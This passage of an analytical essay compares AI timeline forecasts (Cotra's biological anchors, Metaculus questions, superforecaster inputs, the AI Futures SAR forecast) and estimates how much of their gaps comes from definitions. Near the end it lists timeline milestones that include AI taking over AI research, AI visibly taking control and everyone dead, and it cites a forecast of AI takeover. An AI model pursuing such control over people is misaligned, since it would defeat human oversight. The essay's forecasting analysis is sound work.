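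If the crowd adopts her definition first, its wait rises from six years to nine, and adopting her slower pace adds another nine. Definitions then explain a quarter of the 12-year gap. If it adopts her pace first, its wait rises from six years to 12, and her definition adds another six, or half the gap. The order matters because a harder definition adds more years when progress is slower. Those extra years depend on both the definition and the pace, so no calculation can assign them to either alone. Averaging the two results attributes 4.5 years to definitions, but that is only a convention for dividing the shared years.

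### The 2022 gap

The simplest estimate for 2022 adds the crowd's 3.4-year delay to the strong question's median of 2039 or 2040. That gives 2042 or 2043, nine or ten years earlier than the biological anchors forecast of 2052. On this estimate, definitions account for a little over a quarter of the gap.

A quarter may be an overestimate. The 3.4 years end with a boom in measured growth, whereas 2052 is when a training run becomes affordable. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* similarly distinguishes TAI's arrival in a laboratory from its adoption by society. If training and adoption took two years, only 1.4 of the 3.4 years would separate the tests from affordable compute. If they took four, the compute would become affordable before any system passed the tests. The definitions alone would then make Cotra's date earlier than the crowd's, but it was later.

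Other evidence points to a longer definitional gap. The 3.4-year forecast dates from 2025 and 2026, and forecasters who expected slower progress in 2022 might have given a longer delay. Metaculus also has a question on when transformative AI will arrive. The page for Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) showed a median of December 2040 for that question in September 2025, from 162 forecasters. The strong question's median a month later was June 2033, seven and a half years earlier. That difference would account for about 60% of the 2022 gap, but it could easily be off by several years because it compares the medians of two different groups.

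### The same definition with different inputs

Hadshar ran a cleaner test for the Forecasting Research Institute in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The test updated Cotra's model with predictions by superforecasters in the 2022 tournament about computing prices, spending on the largest AI experiments and the efficiency of image classifiers. Hadshar kept everything else the same, including the definition of TAI and the compute needed to train it.

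| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

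The chance that the compute would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%. Hadshar gives the new median as about 2090 here and about 2080 in the companion article on timelines. The model's probabilities were 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, and a straight line between them reaches 50% in 2088. Either way, the median moved by roughly 30 to 40 years with no change in the definition, which is more than twice the gap between Cotra and Metaculus.

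Spending made the most difference. Cotra estimated what companies could afford if they believed a transformative model was within reach, which came to about $100 billion for a final training run in 2040. Many superforecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. If $35 million doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches only about $130 million by 2040 and $300 million by 2050. Cotra's developer would be spending more than 700 times as much in 2040. Making up a factor of 700 takes between seven and 11 years at the growth rates in her model, so the difference in 2040 spending alone accounts for most of the 2022 gap.

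Some of the disagreement about inputs came from differing definitions. The tournament forecasts used the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get, which she put at a factor of two or three. Hadshar thinks this explains most of the difference in operations per dollar. The superforecasters' faster rate of algorithmic progress was only for image classifiers, but slowing it to allow for this barely changed the model's output. The difference in spending is harder to attribute to definitions, since both forecasts were for the most expensive training run.

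The superforecasters' most aggressive inputs combined the cheapest hardware, highest spending and fastest algorithmic progress they thought plausible. Even these gave a median of about 2065, 13 years after Cotra's.

The same thing happened in a second model, Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which gave a median of 2036 with its default settings. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the superforecasters' inputs moved the median to 2065. The tournament experts' inputs moved it to 2052, even though they started from the same current spending as Epoch AI, $60 million. Spending growth was again the biggest cause. Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' was 6% to 11%.

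None of this makes 2080 a good forecast. Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the largest training run in 2023 was already well above the superforecasters' median for 2024. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress in 2025 and 2026 more than anyone else. Better inputs would move Cotra's date earlier, as newer data did for Davidson's model. Ordinary disagreements about prices and budgets can move a compute model's date by a decade or more in either direction.

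### Older forecasts and other methods

Biological anchors was two years old in October 2022, and AI had advanced quickly since its release. Forecasts on the weak question show how much this could matter. The Metaculus median was around 2050 in early 2020, close to the 2052 that Cotra's model gave for TAI later that year. By October 2022 the Metaculus median had moved to 2028, and that shift accounts for almost all of the resulting 24-year gap between the two forecasts.

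The forecast for the strong question moved just as fast a little later. Convergence Analysis reports that Metaculus' median for AGI went from 2041 to 2031 between February 2023 and February 2024. The gap between that median and 2052 therefore grew from 11 years to 21.

By August 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040, ten years earlier than in the 2020 model. Using the newer date removes nearly the whole gap. She had also lowered the bar for TAI, but she expected AI to meet the old bar soon after the new one, so her date for the original kind of TAI would also have been in the early 2040s. Most of the ten-year change therefore came from her new view of how AI would become transformative, rather than from the new definition.

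The effect of method is the hardest to measure. The models in Epoch AI's 2022 review had medians ranging from 2052 to after the year 3000. Their average, weighted by how much Epoch AI's staff trusted each one, was 2089, while the forecasts based on judgment gave 2045. The judgment-based forecasts also don't group clearly by definition. Cotra and Karnofsky worked at the same organisation and both forecast TAI, but their medians were 2040 and 2060. The Metaculus crowd and Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, both predicted when AI would pass some kind of test, and gave 2039 and 2043.

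The superforecasters' probabilities for 2070 partly separate the effect of method from that of definition. Cotra's model with their inputs gave 35% for affordable compute, while their direct judgments were 13% for AGI and 3.75% for TAI. The step from 35% to 13% is mostly due to method, although the events also differ, and the step from 13% to 3.75% is due to definition. How much definition seems to explain depends on the scale. In percentage points, the first step accounts for 22 of the 31 points. In odds, the two steps are about equal, each a reduction by a factor of a little under four.

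For 2022, a reasonable estimate is that definitions account for one to four years of the gap, or roughly a tenth to a third of it. The lower end assumes that training and adoption take up most of the delay between affordable compute and growth. The upper end is slightly longer than the delay in the crowd's own forecasts. Definitions could account for seven years if the forecast for transformative AI is a better guide. It is much more certain that the other parts were large, because changing either the inputs or the forecast date moves the answer by ten years or more, even with the same definition.

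### The late 2026 gap

By late 2026 the order had reversed. If SAR arrives in mid-2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, it will come 2.8 years before the strong question's median date as of early December. This seems strange at first, because a machine that can outdo the best human research team sounds more advanced than one that can pass an exam and build a model car.

Part of the gap was due to timing. The November forecast for SAR differed by 3.4 years from the October Metaculus forecast, which predated METR's report.

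The robotic task, which SAR doesn't include, is the most plausible definitional explanation for the rest of the gap. If it explained all of the rest, Metaculus forecasters would agree that AI will take over AI research in about 2027, and they would give early dates for any test without a physical task. There is some evidence for this, since in October 2025 their median for Barnett's difficult Turing test was four years earlier than for the strong question. The difference has probably shrunk since then, because four years before April 2030 is already in the past, but it could still be close to three years.

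Other forecasts for purely mental work are later. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of AGI arriving by 2039 at 25%, even if it only has to do desk work and assuming it arrives this century. These experts are different people, they judged a broader standard than SAR, and they answered before METR's report. Still, their forecast shows that removing the robot requirement doesn't bring everyone to 2027.

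Metaculus' question on superintelligence draws on a more relevant group of forecasters. Its autumn forecast implied superintelligent AI in January 2030, while Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Superintelligence may be a higher standard than TED-AI, and adding medians is unreliable, but neither event involves a model car, so the model-car requirement can't easily explain the difference of about two years.

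Waiting for someone to run the tests could add some delay, since a laboratory with a SAR might have no interest in MMLU or in assembling a model Ferrari. If this were the main cause, it should affect the weak question even more, because the strong question can also be settled without the tests, by a developer's statement or a committee. The weak question's median was September 2027, about the same as SAR. That date may already include a year or so of waiting for a tester, but there is no sign that forecasters expect a three-year wait for the strong question.

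Slow resolution explains even less of the gap, because Metaculus backdates the answer. If forecasters thought a system had already qualified but the question had not yet been resolved, they would put substantial probability on past dates. But the strong question's lower quartile was March 2028.

Secrecy could add more to the gap than paperwork. The strong question is about when a system will be "publicly announced", and an AI company might use a SAR internally for months before telling anyone. SAR's date would then be earlier even if forecasters agreed about the technology.

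The AI Futures forecast is also conditional on no deliberate slowdown, which adds to the gap. Suppose Metaculus forecasters otherwise agreed with the forecast but saw a 25% chance of a slowdown lasting many years. Their median would be the date when the no-slowdown forecast reaches 67%, because 0.75 × 0.67 is about 0.5. If that forecast goes from 50% to 67% within a year, the condition adds less than a year to the gap.

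Together, the robot, the testing, the secrecy and the condition could plausibly account for one or two of the 2.8 years, or roughly a third to two-thirds. This estimate is less reliable than the one for 2022 because it relies on guessing Metaculus forecasters' views on SAR from their answers to other questions, and because the robotic task alone might explain the whole gap. But without the robot, the two groups would probably still be a year or two apart.

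### Disagreement about SAR itself

Mowshowitz wrote about the AI Futures forecast eight days after it appeared. He had read the same METR report, used the same milestone and also gave an overall judgment, so the two forecasts matched in definition, method and date about as closely as any in this field. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under", while Lifland and colleagues all thought it likely. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

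Agreeing on a definition left only a small disagreement. If Lifland and colleagues would say 60% and Mowshowitz 40%, their medians might be less than a year apart. The AI Futures team's own methods gave dates for the same milestone that differed by more than that, from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

Mowshowitz complained that people compare "timelines" for quite different things. He listed six, each counting the time until something else happens:

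- somebody develops an AI system with particular capabilities;
- AI has some impact in the physical world;
- human decisions can no longer change how things turn out, which he calls the Point of No Return;
- AI has taken over AI research, with people effectively out of the loop;
- AI has visibly taken control;
- everyone is dead.

The dates for the strong question and SAR both mark when AI reaches a capability. A company could have a SAR and still keep people in charge of its research, so AI might take over the research later than the SAR date suggests. Cotra defined TAI by what it could do to the economy, which puts it between a capability and an impact. Her model estimates when training TAI becomes affordable, which is neither a capability nor an impact.

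Different definitions can also hide a disagreement. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Paul Christiano saw a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Their dates are perhaps two or three years apart. But if a takeover needs something like superintelligence, Christiano must expect superintelligence before his takeover date, so they disagree by more than their dates suggest.

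### Could definitions explain much more, or much less?

The best case that definitions explain a larger share of the gap comes from people who doubt that very capable AI would quickly transform the economy. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected only modest growth even with very capable AI by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert considering rapid AI progress gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050. Someone with these views could expect AI to pass the strong question's tests in 2040 and still think that a boom was decades away, if it came at all. That person would expect more than 12 years between AGI and an economic transformation, so definitions alone could explain a 12-year gap without any disagreement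 about the technology.

This is a good reason not to treat a date for AGI as a date for rapid growth, but it explains the 2022 gap less well, because Cotra's model doesn't estimate how long growth takes to respond. Those economists could accept 2052 as the year a transformative model becomes affordable and still expect the boom in 2080, or they could reject the idea that such a model would be transformative. Their doubts would instead explain a gap between the strong question and a forecast of measured growth.

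The best argument that definitions account for a smaller share of the gap is that the dates keep moving while the definitions stay the same. The strong question's median moved almost three years earlier between June and early December 2026, about as far as the remaining gap to SAR, without any change to its criteria. The AI Futures Project also moved its SAR forecast earlier between August and November. Mowshowitz thought many people should have made these changes months before, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress. If he is right, even a new forecast can be out of date when it appears, and two people with the same definitions and evidence may differ only because one revised their forecast more recently.

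The choice of forecasters matters too. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. The tournament's superforecasters gave a much later date than the Metaculus crowd, even for an easier list of tests.
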